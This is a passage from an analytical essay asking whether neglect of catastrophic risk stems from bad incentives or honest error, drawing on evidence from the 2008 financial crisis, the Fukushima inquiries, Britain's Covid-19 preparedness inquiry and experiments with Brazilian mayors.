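Even after allowing for capital requirements, a banker who ignored risk would have bought BBB bonds. AA bonds required no more capital than AAA bonds and paid nearly twice as much. Yet at the end of 2006, the four largest bank holding companies held almost thirty times as much in the top three kinds of bond as in A-rated ones.

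This evidence is good but not conclusive. The figures for the four companies combine AAA and AA bonds and include bonds backed by car loans and credit cards. The older data behind the claim about AAA bonds show commercial banks holding nothing rated lower, which Friedman and Kraus find implausible. Nearly two thirds of banks' mortgage bonds came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and buying those shows caution but not misplaced trust in a rating. A banker who wanted to take risks had to get them past his superiors, and an AAA bond that paid slightly more than other safe bonds would have been a good way to hide them.

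Other evidence counts against the idea that banks gambled because they expected a rescue. Many banks too small to be rescued bought the same AAA bonds as the giants. Isil Erel, Taylor Nadauld and René Stulz found that holdings of highly rated bonds, relative to a bank's size, rose with size only up to $50 billion in assets, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Why did U.S. banks invest in highly-rated securitization tranches?* (2011). The banks most likely to expect a rescue were above that level. But the researchers also found that banks which packaged mortgages into bonds held more of them, and they think these banks wanted to convince investors that the bonds were sound. Friedman and Kraus emphasise a different motive, saving capital.

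The regulators' mistake is harder to explain by greed, since they earned no bonuses from mortgage bonds. Causes of the Crisis' *Three Myths about the Crisis* (2009) points out that America had never had a significant nationwide housing bubble, and that sober experts, including future Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, saw no bubble this time. People who assess catastrophic risks often lack a precedent too. But some economists were already debating whether house prices were unrealistically high, and regulators had received more specific warnings. The Securities and Exchange Commission's inspector general found that staff knew of "numerous potential red flags" at the investment bank Bear Stearns before it collapsed, but took no action to limit the risks.

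Bad incentives may also cause mistaken beliefs. A reviewer for Mises Wire objects that Friedman and Kraus fall back on the lack of competition between rating agencies to explain why the ratings were wrong. If the agencies were careless because they had no rivals to fear, bankers made an honest mistake by trusting people who had little incentive to be accurate.

### Inferring motives from results

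Friedman also objects to how economists reach their conclusions. In Causes of the Crisis (2010), he complains that they tend to reduce human error to "misaligned incentives". They see a disaster, find someone whose pay rewarded the decisions behind it, and conclude that the pay caused it. But almost every decision benefits someone, so they will find a culprit this way even when everyone involved was sincerely mistaken.

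Governments spend too little on preventing pandemics, and politicians gain little by spending more, but it doesn't follow that weak incentives cause the underspending. One would also have to show that politicians understood the danger, or that similar politicians with better incentives did more.

Friedman and Kraus compare JPMorgan and Citigroup, two large American banks that could both have profited from the Recourse Rule. Citigroup bought the bonds heavily, while JPMorgan judged them too risky and mostly stayed out. If the two banks' incentives were similar, their beliefs must account for much of the difference. This is only one pair of banks, though, and Friedman conceded in 2009 that nobody would know for certain why bankers bought the bonds until someone asked them in confidence.

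### What mortgage managers did with their own houses

The Adam Smith Institute's *When ignorance trumps incentives*, summarizing Friedman and Kraus's argument, suggests that researchers could compare how bankers behaved where their jobs rewarded risk and where they didn't, instead of asking them. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) did this by looking at bankers' own homes. A manager may get a bonus for selling bad mortgage bonds but not for overpaying for a house, so if she expects house prices to collapse, she has good reason not to buy one.

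Cheng and colleagues picked 400 mid-level managers, such as traders and vice presidents, who worked on mortgages and had attended the industry's main conference in Las Vegas in early 2006. They deliberately included many from the firms most involved in the crisis. Some of the managers sold mortgage bonds and others invested in them. They all had to understand how the bonds were priced, so they were well placed to see trouble coming.

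There were two comparison groups of 400. The first group were analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders. They worked for similar financial firms and also received large bonuses in the boom, but had no special knowledge of housing. The second group were lawyers who did not work in real estate, matched to the managers by age and location. Public records showed every home each person bought or sold from 2000 to 2010.

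House prices in twenty large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Cheng and colleagues treated 2004 to 2006 as the bubble period. Managers who saw the crash coming might have sold homes during those years, or at least avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones, and they should have made more money on housing than the other groups. If they knew their bonuses wouldn't last, they should also have bought cheaper homes relative to their income.

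| | Mortgage managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Average price of homes bought in 2004–06, as a multiple of income | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Return by the end of 2010, compared with keeping the homes owned in 2000 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

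The managers did none of the things that foresight would predict. They bought most eagerly in 2005, near the top of the market. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, they made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners that year than the analysts did, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Their trading also cost them about 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' trading did.

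The differences between the managers and the lawyers were mostly too small to rule out chance, and so were those between the managers and the analysts in 2004 and 2006. The claim that managers were unusually optimistic therefore rests mainly on the comparison with analysts. But the claim that they didn't foresee the crash doesn't depend on their differing from either group, because managers who foresaw it should have bought less than the lawyers, and they didn't.

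Managers who sold the bonds did 6 percentage points worse with their own homes than managers who invested in the bonds. If the sellers had knowingly passed bad bonds to gullible customers, they should have done better. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest did 6.7 points worse than those at the firms whose shares held up best.

Cheng and colleagues checked several ways managers could have protected themselves when buying houses. Borrowing an unusually large share of the price would have left more of any loss to the lender, but managers didn't do this. They also didn't favour states where lenders can't pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets. In 2007 and 2008 they sold somewhat more homes than the analysts, but the difference came mainly from managers who had lost their jobs. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the managers' full finances, so some managers may have bet against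 housing in other ways, although such bets were difficult and costly.

### What the house purchases leave open

The managers' ignorance doesn't prove that ignorance caused the bad lending. In terms of the first section's model, the study shows that *k*, the chance that people understand a risk, was low, but it doesn't measure *m*, the chance that they would have acted if they had understood. In Econbrowser's *Understanding the housing bubble*, the economist James Hamilton suggests imagining a manager who knew exactly what would happen to her pay and career. If she would have made the same decisions anyway, the basic problem was her incentives. She would presumably not have bought a second home, but it is much less clear whether she would have stopped selling the bonds.

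Cheng and colleagues say in a column about their study that its findings don't contradict the evidence that bad incentives made lenders careless. A lender who will sell a mortgage within weeks loses little if the borrower later defaults, so he has little reason to check the borrower's income. He can know that many of his loans are bad without expecting house prices to fall across the country. Optimism about prices would make him even more careless, because a borrower in trouble can usually sell a house that has gained value and repay the loan.

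The study also tested whether managers thought a crash was likely and imminent. Someone who gave it a 10% chance might still have bought a house. This limits how far the findings apply to catastrophic risk, where officials usually fail by neglecting a danger they correctly think is unlikely.

### Bank chiefs who lost fortunes

The managers had no say over their banks' strategy, but the chief executives did, and many of them owned very large stakes in their banks. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) asked whether banks did better in the crisis if their CEOs' interests were closer to those of shareholders. They found no evidence that these banks did better and some evidence that they did worse. Banks that paid their CEOs more in options or cash bonuses did no worse than others. CEOs did not sell shares before or during the crisis, and they suffered very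 large losses. An earlier version of the study found the same pattern whether or not a bank had received government assistance, and no sign that CEOs had hedged against a fall in the share price.

Friedman and Kraus conclude that bank chiefs who kept their shares must not have known about the risk, or they would have sold. Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers lost about $1 billion. James Cayne of Bear Stearns lost about $900 million while absorbed in building a grand new headquarters for his bank. It is hard to believe that either man expected his bank to fail.

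But someone who loses a bet may have understood the odds. Suppose a bank has $5 of shareholders' money and $95 of borrowed money, and can make a bet with a 90% chance of gaining $4 and a 10% chance of losing $40. On average the bet loses 40 cents. But shareholders can't lose more than their $5, so on average they gain $3.10, and lenders or taxpayers cover the remaining losses. A chief executive who knew these odds and cared only about shareholders' returns would take the bet and keep her shares. One time in ten she would be ruined and would look as if she had never seen the danger. This could also explain why banks whose chief executives' interests were better aligned with shareholders' did no better.

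Most people would hesitate to risk a fortune on such a bet, so the losses are still some evidence of ignorance. The evidence is weaker for people with money elsewhere. Cayne later remarked that a man who has $1.6 billion and loses $1 billion is not exactly crippled, although Friedman argues that critics have quoted this out of context. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) set out the rival hypothesis, that pay encouraged executives to take risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. They quote earlier research on Bear Stearns and Lehman which concluded that the influence of incentives "should not be dismissed". Executives keep the money they have already taken out in bonuses and share sales, even if their remaining shares become worthless.

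The evidence from bankers' houses and shares makes it unlikely that most bankers saw the crash coming and carried on regardless. It doesn't explain why so many well-informed people were wrong in the same direction.

### Beliefs that cost the believer nothing

One answer is that people believe what suits them. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan applies this idea to voters. He argues that people stop reasoning carefully about subjects where they gain nothing from being right. He calls this *rational irrationality*, because a person who holds a comforting false belief gets the comfort, while nearly all the harm falls on other people.

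Suppose a voter finds it comforting to believe that severe pandemics belong to the past, and the comfort is worth $5 to her. If the party that neglects pandemics wins, each of 100 million people will lose $1,000. Her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, so voting on her belief costs her an average of a hundredth of a cent and everyone else a combined average of $10,000. She would think more carefully about whether her own roof leaks, because she would pay for the whole mistake herself.

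Caplan's theory differs from the older idea that voters stay ignorant because becoming informed isn't worth the effort. Ignorance alone might do little harm in a large election. If 99% of voters choose at random, their votes split almost evenly and the informed 1% decide the result. Biased errors don't cancel out. If the same 99% lean only 51 to 49 towards the worse party, that party gets 50.49% of the vote and wins even if every informed voter opposes it.

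An official deciding about a pandemic stockpile is in much the same position as Caplan's voter. Her vote in the cabinet has more influence than a ballot in an election, but the public still bears nearly all the harm if she is wrong.

The house purchases are compatible with this account, even though the managers bore the losses from their own mistakes and so had reason to think carefully about housing at home. People can't easily hold one belief at work and another at home. The average home the managers bought cost about $760,000, so a 30% fall in price would lose the buyer about $230,000. Those who bought during the boom had an average income of $339,000 a year. Someone who needed to be optimistic about housing to keep such a job could come out ahead even after losing that much on a house. Hardly anyone would make this calculation consciously, but it is easy to keep believing something when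 a large income depends on it.

### When denial spreads

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou models how whole organisations can come to share a comfortable belief. People in the model care both about what will happen and about how they feel about the future, and they can choose how to interpret and remember bad news. Bénabou shows that denial spreads when it harms others in the group and is self-limiting when it benefits them.

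A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A manager receives bad news about her firm. If she faces it, she will live in dread, which she minds as much as losing 20 cents for every dollar she expects to lose. If she explains it away, she avoids the dread but will make mistakes that cost her $15,000. Her colleagues' mistakes will also cost her money, and neither choice will prevent that.

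| Her colleagues | Loss she must expect | Cost of dread if she faces it | Cost of her own mistakes if she denies it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face the news | $50,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | Faces it |
| Deny the news | $150,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | Denies it |

When a person's colleagues deny a risk, their denial makes the future worse and therefore more painful to think about, so she denies the risk too. The same people could have settled on realism if they had started out realistic.

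Now suppose that the people in denial work for a rival firm, which will pay a good price for her bad bonds. If nobody else were in denial, she would expect to lose $100,000, and the dread would cost her $20,000, so she would prefer denial. The rival's mistake cuts her expected loss to $20,000 and the cost of dread to $4,000. She now prefers to be realistic, so denial spreads no further.

Neglect of catastrophic risk meets the model's condition for spreading. If a minister's colleagues ignore a pandemic threat, she is in more danger and can do little about it alone. The model also implies that realism and delusion "trickle down from the leaders", in the words of the abstract of *Groupthink* (2013). A leader's mistakes harm her staff far more than theirs harm her, so they have more reason to share her denial than she has to share theirs. Training junior analysts would then achieve little if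 the permanent secretary still refused to hear bad news.

In this model, people deny the danger to avoid dread, even when they have no financial reason to. This puts denial between the two explanations of neglect, bad incentives and bad reasoning. The belief is mistaken and sincerely held, but it spares the person dread, and better evidence alone might not change her mind.

Evidence that real organisations behave like this is mostly anecdotal. In slides on the paper, Bénabou cites the official finding that optimistic thinking at NASA undermined decisions before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, and the red flags at Bear Stearns. Both examples come from disasters, and nobody investigates organisations that were just as optimistic but lucky. The regulators who did nothing about Bear Stearns might also have been afraid of blame. Managers at the worst-hit firms had poor housing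 returns, which fits the model better because their futures depended most on their colleagues' mistakes, but those returns could have other explanations.

### Telling a paid-for belief from an honest mistake

What people do with their own money can show whether they knew about a danger, but not why they didn't know, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge about their own tests. A manager who was honestly mistaken and one who had talked herself into optimism would both have bought a second home. Telling them apart would require changing either the evidence managers see or the rewards they face, while holding the other constant.

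| What changes | Official who knows the danger | Official with a paid-for belief | Official who is honestly mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own money or safety is at stake | Protects herself | Often repeats the error | Repeats the error |
| She gets clear evidence, with the same rewards | Does nothing new | Finds reasons to doubt it | Changes her mind |
| She gains from being right, with the same evidence | Acts on what she knows | Changes her mind | Changes little |

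The last row needs some care because an honestly mistaken official might work harder, and so find her error, if accuracy were better rewarded. The test is therefore clearest when she already has the relevant evidence and only needs to read it fairly.

In an experiment cited by Cheng and colleagues, Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper varied the pay contracts of loan officers at commercial banks and found that badly designed contracts distorted the officers' judgement and beliefs. This suggests that pay can change what people think as well as what they do. However, loan officers judge small, frequent risks, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on pandemic planners.

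The closest equivalent of the house test for officials would be to check their private precautions. If pandemic planners kept masks and months of food at home while telling ministers that the country was well prepared, that would suggest they knew it wasn't. Planners who kept no such supplies might be either honestly mistaken or in denial.

Another useful test is whether people turn down freely available information. Friedman discusses a story that Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England told in a speech. A banker said that banks had no incentive to test themselves against severe shocks, because bankers would lose their jobs in such a shock and the authorities would have to step in. Friedman replies that a banker who expects to be fired gains nothing from his bank's rescue. But if the story is true, the banker's incentives made him truly ignorant, because he had no reason to find out how his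 bank would fare in a severe shock.

Incentives may also affect who works at a firm, which experiments on individuals would miss. Kling, in *Knowledge vs. Incentives*, notes that bad incentives in the mortgage business could have selected people who already believed in the boom. Cheng and colleagues add that firms may prefer over-optimistic staff because they cost less to motivate. Each person's belief could then be an honest mistake, even though the firm's incentives explain why so many of its staff shared it. Detecting this would require recording people's views before they took the job and comparing them with the views of those who left or never got it.

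### Matching the remedy to the error

An honestly mistaken official needs better evidence. The legislators who underestimate voters' interest in preparedness may be honestly mistaken, because they would gain by judging it correctly.

Friedman concludes instead that governments should regulate less. In a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, he writes that if people in markets make honest mistakes, "the case for regulation loses considerable force", since regulators will make the same ones. Uniform rules are also dangerous because they can spread a mistake to every firm at once, while firms left alone will make different bets, and some will be right, as JPMorgan was. But variety protects a banking system only because the careful banks survive the careless ones. If 100 laboratories each choose their own way of handling a dangerous virus, one bad choice could start a pandemic that harms the other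 99 and everyone else. For such risks, a common minimum standard is safer even if regulators sometimes get it wrong.

People who know the danger and ignore it need different incentives, such as liability for the harm. If people underestimate the danger because they are rewarded for doing so, the new incentives have to reward accuracy. Scoring officials' forecasts could do this where events soon show who was right. If the problem is that optimistic people get the jobs, appointing people with a record of unwelcome but accurate warnings would do more than retraining current staff.

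Giving people a larger stake in the outcome can backfire when they are in denial together. Suppose the firm in the example above makes the manager hold twice as many shares, so that her expected loss rises from $50,000 to $100,000. Her dread now costs her $20,000 instead of $10,000. If her own decisions barely affect the share price, her mistakes still cost her about $15,000, so she switches from realism to denial even though her colleagues are still realistic. This might help explain why banks whose chief executives had large stakes did no better in the crisis, but no one has tested it. Cheng and colleagues similarly warn that making executives hold shares for longer, or giving shareholders more say over pay, may not prevent the next crisis if beliefs remain distorted.

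When it is unclear whether bad incentives or mistaken beliefs are causing the neglect, it makes sense to give officials clear evidence first, because this is usually cheaper and easier than creating new incentives. Their response also helps show which cause is at work, so in cases such as Covid planning it is worth asking what officials did with any warnings they received.

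## What official inquiries blamed

People inside the responsible institutions had recorded specific warnings before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and before Covid-19 reached Britain. Official inquiries later read those records and questioned many of the people involved. Their conclusions differed more than their evidence did. In Japan, investigators appointed by parliament concluded that a power company and its regulators had put their own interests ahead of public safety, which fits the incentive explanation. The British inquiry put more weight on flawed risk assessment and groupthink, which fits the reasoning explanation.

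### What TEPCO knew about the tsunami

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Workers could not keep the reactors cool, three reactor cores were damaged, and 146,520 people had to leave their homes.

Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* reconstructs the company's earlier decisions, largely from evidence that emerged in court from 2017 onwards. In 2002 a government research body had warned that an earthquake off the Fukushima coast could cause a major tsunami. In spring 2008 engineers working for TEPCO used that warning to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Four of the six reactors stood only 10 metres above the sea, and the plant's design assumed a wave of less than 6 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 14 metres at the plant.

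TEPCO's tsunami specialists wanted to build defences. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided instead to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question, and to keep the old assumption until it answered. The specialists' own manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw this as "buying time". The next year the specialists proposed a team drawn from several departments, but the company rejected that too. A colleague asked Sakai whether he could really take the problem to busy manufacturers while the wave height was still unsettled, pending the study Muto had requested.

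Some precautions would have been cheap. Okuyama lists waterproof doors, sealed pipe openings and spare power supplies on higher ground. Another operator, the Japan Atomic Power Company, flood-proofed buildings at its Tokai Daini plant in 2008 and 2009 for 33 million yen, or about $400,000.

By the end of 2010, TEPCO's engineers may have known of an estimate that the yearly chance of a wave above 10 metres was slightly less than 1 in 10,000. Suppose it was 1 in 20,000 and the plant had 20 years left to run, for a total chance of 0.1%. Flood-proofing that cost 33 million yen and always worked would have paid for itself if an accident cost more than 33 billion yen, or about $2,800 for each person evacuated. The work could have cost many times more at Fukushima and still been well worth the money for the public. But a manager who expected to spend three years in his post faced only a 1 in 6,700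 chance of such a wave in that time.

### Collusion or a safety myth

The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), appointed by Japan's parliament, blamed the accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the plant's operator, and called the relationship a typical example of regulatory capture. It found that TEPCO and its main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The agency gave no specific instructions, and TEPCO took no protective steps.

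The commission found that NISA had told power companies they did not need to plan for a total loss of power, on the grounds that it was unlikely and other safeguards existed. NISA then asked the companies to write the report justifying this. The commission had to use its legal powers to get proof, because NISA had not responded to several requests. NISA also knew that TEPCO was late with a safety review of the plant. The review was due in June 2009, and TEPCO had decided on its own to postpone it to January 2016.

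According to the Diet commission, TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. NISA, a nuclear regulator, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A second regulator began revising its guidelines for nuclear emergencies in 2006, but worried that extra precautions would alarm residents who had repeatedly heard that nuclear power was safe.

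The commission blamed ignorance as well as self-interest, writing that the regulators' lack of expertise had resulted in their capture. In his foreword, its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed Japanese culture, including obedience and a reluctance to question authority. Okuyama is rightly sceptical of the cultural explanation, because many large organisations abroad have the same habits and many Japanese companies don't.

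Three other investigations looked at the same accident. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compares all four.

| Who set it up | Access to evidence | Main explanation for the lack of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| The Cabinet | Almost 800 interviews, but no legal power to compel cooperation | A "myth of safety" among operators and government |
| The Diet | Almost 1,200 people interviewed, with legal power to obtain documents | Collusion between regulators and operators |
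| A private think tank | More than 300 interviews, but TEPCO's top executives refused to take part | A safety myth that grew out of decades of promoting nuclear power, and weak regulators |
| TEPCO | About 600 employees interviewed, plus company records | A tsunami too large to foresee |

The Cabinet's investigators found that operators and officials believed severe accidents could never happen at Japanese plants. The investigators did not explain how this belief arose or discuss the close ties between regulators and power companies.

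The private investigators did explain the belief in safety. Governments had promoted nuclear power since the 1950s by stressing its safety, and officials avoided evacuation drills because these might frighten the public and lead towns to refuse reactors. The belief was therefore useful to the people who held it, much as optimism about house prices was useful to mortgage managers. The industry had promised that accidents were impossible, and preparing for one would have cast doubt on that promise. On this account, the safety myth blamed by the Cabinet's inquiry and the collusion blamed by the Diet's inquiry reinforced each other.

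Okuyama adds a more ordinary explanation, that the managers who overruled the specialists knew little about tsunamis. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department, later called himself "almost an amateur" on the subject. His deputy admitted to prosecutors that there were no particular scientific grounds for setting aside the specialists' judgement. Okuyama thinks the main obstacle was the divide between the tsunami specialists and the reactor engineers, who held the important jobs. Sakai even encouraged his staff to take up smoking so they could talk to managers in the smoking room. Managers might have dismissed a warning from such a low-status group even if nobody at TEPCO had feared a lawsuit.

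But TEPCO's staff also lobbied to influence what outsiders heard about the risk. On 3 March 2011, eight days before the disaster, they asked education ministry officials to reword a draft warning about huge tsunamis on that coast, and the officials started revising it.

### What Britain left unfinished

*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and focused on influenza. Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, accepts that influenza deserved priority because it was the most predictable threat. But she objects that officials planned for little else, although coronaviruses had already caused the SARS outbreak of 2002 and the MERS outbreaks that began in 2012.

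She also found that groupthink often undermined the advice ministers received, and that advisers did not have enough freedom to dissent. Ministers, who often had no training in emergencies, heard too narrow a range of opinion and did not challenge it enough.

Part of the failure was a plain error of reasoning, which officials could have made without any bad motive. They planned separately for pandemic influenza and for dangerous new infections, which they expected to affect a few hundred people. Neither plan covered a new infection that spread as widely as influenza.

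However, some officials had noticed the gap. In September 2016 the Department of Health's board recognised that having to track or quarantine thousands of people would raise "significant issues". The department had begun to study how East Asian countries used quarantine, but it put the work on hold in a "workload prioritisation exercise" and had not resumed it by 2020. In November 2019 the department agreed to a programme that included emergency plans and quarantine facilities at ports, but the programme was unfinished when the pandemic arrived.

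It was also unclear who was responsible for preparing. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 struck, told the inquiry that a massive expansion of testing was obviously necessary, but that Public Health England had refused to use private laboratories. Duncan Selbie, who ran the agency, said that mass testing had never been part of its plan. Livermore found that responsibility was also unclear among American agencies.

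Hallett writes that preparation is expensive, that the emergency may never happen, and that politicians may be tempted to focus on immediate problems instead. Limited funding left health services with little room to expand in an emergency, and hospitals already ran at full capacity every winter. A testing system that could grow quickly would have needed significant investment.

Other preparations were cheap. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes "hibernated" studies, which scientists design in advance and start as soon as a new disease appears. Between 2009 and January 2020, the government committed about £3.8 million to nine of them. That is about £380,000 a year, or less than 0.04% of the £1 billion that the main public funder of health research spends annually.

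Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic in 2016, provides the best evidence that ignorance was not the whole explanation. Its final report found that Britain's preparations were "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". According to Peters in *Lloyd*, an article in a local government magazine, the inquiry heard that central government kept the lessons secret from local councils. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that officials planned to fix the gaps by 2018 but had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations by June 2020. Expecting influenza was therefore not their only mistake, since they had not finished preparing for influenza either.

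This fits the incentive explanation but doesn't prove it, because officials may have honestly judged that other work mattered more. The phrase "workload prioritisation exercise" leaves unclear whether they ranked tasks by danger to the public or by what ministers were likely to ask about.

### What Hallett recommended and how the government replied

Most of Hallett's ten recommendations aim to improve the quality of decisions. She wants officials to consider a wider range of scenarios, collect better data and hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. She also wants outside "red teams" to challenge the prevailing view and a new independent body to advise governments.

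Two of her proposals would also change incentives a little. Governments would have to publish the lessons of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six. They would also have to report to their legislatures on preparedness at least every three years. A minister who had left 14 of 22 recommendations unfinished could then expect questions about it.

Hallett gave governments six months to respond and had received their replies by 17 January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. In its June 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) listed the recommendation on reporting to legislatures as closed. That may be premature, since the recommendation's success depends on whether ministers still report candidly in ten or twenty years, when fewer people remember the pandemic.

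In March 2026 the UK Government (2026) responded to a later inquiry report on political decisions during the pandemic. That report is less relevant here because it mainly covers how ministers handled the emergency rather than why earlier governments had failed to prepare. The inquiry will publish further reports until 2027.

### Why inquiries are weak evidence on causes

Investigators already know which disaster happened. Suppose TEPCO's engineers had produced twenty alarming estimates about different dangers, and managers had put off acting on all of them. After the tsunami, investigators would study the tsunami estimate closely and might never read the other nineteen. They would have trouble judging whether the managers had ignored an unusually good warning or one of many that looked alike at the time.

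Hindsight also affects arguments about money. Hallett calls the enormous cost of Covid-19 proof that spending on preparedness is worthwhile. She is probably right that it is worthwhile, but the cost alone can't show this. A minister deciding in 2016 had to multiply the cost of a pandemic by its probability and by the share of the damage that preparation would prevent.

An inquiry's findings also depend on its mandate and powers. The Diet told its commission to examine the history of nuclear policy and the structure of the agencies involved, which is where one would look for regulatory capture. The Cabinet's investigators had no legal power to demand the documents that exposed NISA's dealings with power companies, so their milder verdict may partly reflect weaker evidence.

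Hallett's first report examined the central structures and procedures for emergencies. It covered June 2009 to January 2020, according to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry* (2024), a summary for hospital managers. She treated the allocation of money as a matter for elected politicians. She therefore wrote little about what those politicians stood to gain or lose at elections, but this is poor evidence that elections didn't matter.

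Another reason for caution is that whoever sets up an inquiry may have an interest in its findings, though in Japan those interests did not always push the findings in the expected direction. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party pressed for a parliamentary inquiry partly because it feared that the Cabinet's investigators would blame earlier governments it had led. But the Cabinet's investigators left out collusion, while the resulting Diet commission described a cosy system that had developed largely under Liberal Democratic rule. The commission's finding is more credible because it was awkward for the party that had pushed for the inquiry. On the other hand, *Lessons From Fukushima* describes the Cabinet's report as cautious in its criticism of government.

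In June 2012 TEPCO maintained that nobody could have anticipated the tsunami. That October it admitted that it had known safety improvements were necessary but had not made them because it feared the political, economic and legal consequences. This is close to a confession that incentives caused the neglect. But by then TEPCO wanted permission to restart reactors at another plant and needed to regain public trust, so it had a reason to sound repentant.

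Individual witnesses have interests too. An official looks less guilty if she says she didn't understand the danger than if she says she understood it and did nothing, so she has a reason to claim ignorance, especially if she might be sued. Inquiries that rely on testimony will therefore tend to blame ignorance for some decisions that were calculated. Specialists, by contrast, are tempted to remember their warnings as clearer than they were.

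The most serious problem is that inquiries study failures. Suppose 60% of health ministries suffer from groupthink, and it has no effect on how well they prepare. Inquiries would still find groupthink in 60% of the ministries that failed, and each inquiry could easily mistake it for a cause. To learn whether groupthink matters, investigators would also have to look for it in ministries that did well.

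The top civil servant at Britain's health department told Hallett that South Korea could contain far larger outbreaks of dangerous diseases than Britain could. South Korean officials had learned what such a virus could do from a serious MERS outbreak in 2015, and they probably also came to expect blame if they were unprepared again. As with DuPont and the ozone treaty, knowledge and incentives seem to have improved together.

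An inquiry's recommendations are an even less reliable guide to what caused a failure than its findings. When she launched the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, Hallett said she had chosen recommendations that governments could carry out quickly and at reasonable cost. An inquiry that chooses its recommendations this way will tend to favour red teams and exercises over changes to elections or budgets, whatever caused the failure.

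### What the earlier records support

Emails, minutes and calculations from before a disaster are better evidence than an inquiry's conclusions, because the people who wrote them didn't know what was coming. In both cases, these records show that people inside the institution had identified an important weakness at least two and a half years before it mattered. In the first section's model, *k* was high among specialists but seems to have been lower among the people who could approve the spending.

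At TEPCO, more analysis would probably not have helped, because Muto used a request for more analysis to postpone a decision. A forecasting unit might only have given managers another estimate to send out for study. Better analysis could have helped more in Britain, where it might have exposed the gap between the two sets of plans, but officials would still have had to carry out the remaining recommendations from Exercise Cygnus.

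The records are less clear about why people failed to act. Fear of lawsuits and shutdowns, low status inside the company, staff shortages, and honest disagreement about priorities could all have lowered *m*.

The Japan Atomic Power Company flood-proofed its Tokai Daini plant even though it had the same regulator as TEPCO, which invested in it and supplied it with engineers. Incentives shared by the whole industry therefore can't fully explain TEPCO's inaction. The comparison has limits, because the Diet commission attributed Tokai Daini's escape from a major accident to luck, and admitting that a 15.7-metre wave was possible might have threatened Fukushima's operations far more than installing new doors threatened Tokai Daini's. Even so, finding out why Japan Atomic Power did the work would reveal more about causes than another inquiry into TEPCO.

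## Whether better evidence changes what governments do

Investigators of Fukushima and Covid-19 could only guess how better-informed officials would have acted. Experimenters can test this more directly by giving research findings to some officials, chosen at random, and not to others. If ignorance is the main obstacle, the officials who receive the findings should act differently. Since 2016 economists have tried this with mayors and school principals, and have also tracked what cities did after running their own tests of new ideas.

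### What Brazilian mayors did with research

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments at conferences for Brazilian local leaders (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). In the first, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, guessed how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own town. Each official also received 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn what a real evaluation had found. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth about $36, and 9% more for studies with large samples.

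Officials who saw a result typically moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it. Someone who expected a gain of 12 points and read about a gain of 3 would then expect 9. About 28% did not change their estimate. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials resisted findings that contradicted their expectations. But few mayors' careers depend on one view of early-childhood programmes, so this is weak evidence about how officials who are paid to be optimistic would respond.

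The second experiment tested whether information changes policy. At a conference in 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described trials in which such letters had raised tax payments, and showed a template letter. About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors phoned the towns to ask whether they were sending reminders.

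Attending the session raised the chance that a town sent them by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 32%. The margin of error runs from about zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be much smaller. Tax officials reported about the same effect as the mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were just trying to please the researchers. Some mayors might also have acted on a recommendation with no research behind it.

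This is the best evidence here for the reasoning explanation, because some towns adopted a useful policy after their mayors learned about it. But the mayors already had good reason to want it, since Brazilian towns were short of money and letters are cheap and annoy few people. Even so, on these figures, nearly six in ten towns whose mayors attended sent no reminders.

Mayors in their last permitted term were as likely to attend as other mayors, and Hjort and colleagues found no clear difference in how often the two groups adopted the letters. This is only weak evidence that re-election matters little, because the sample was too small to rule out a difference and mayors who can't run again still have budgets to balance.

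### How officials read a study

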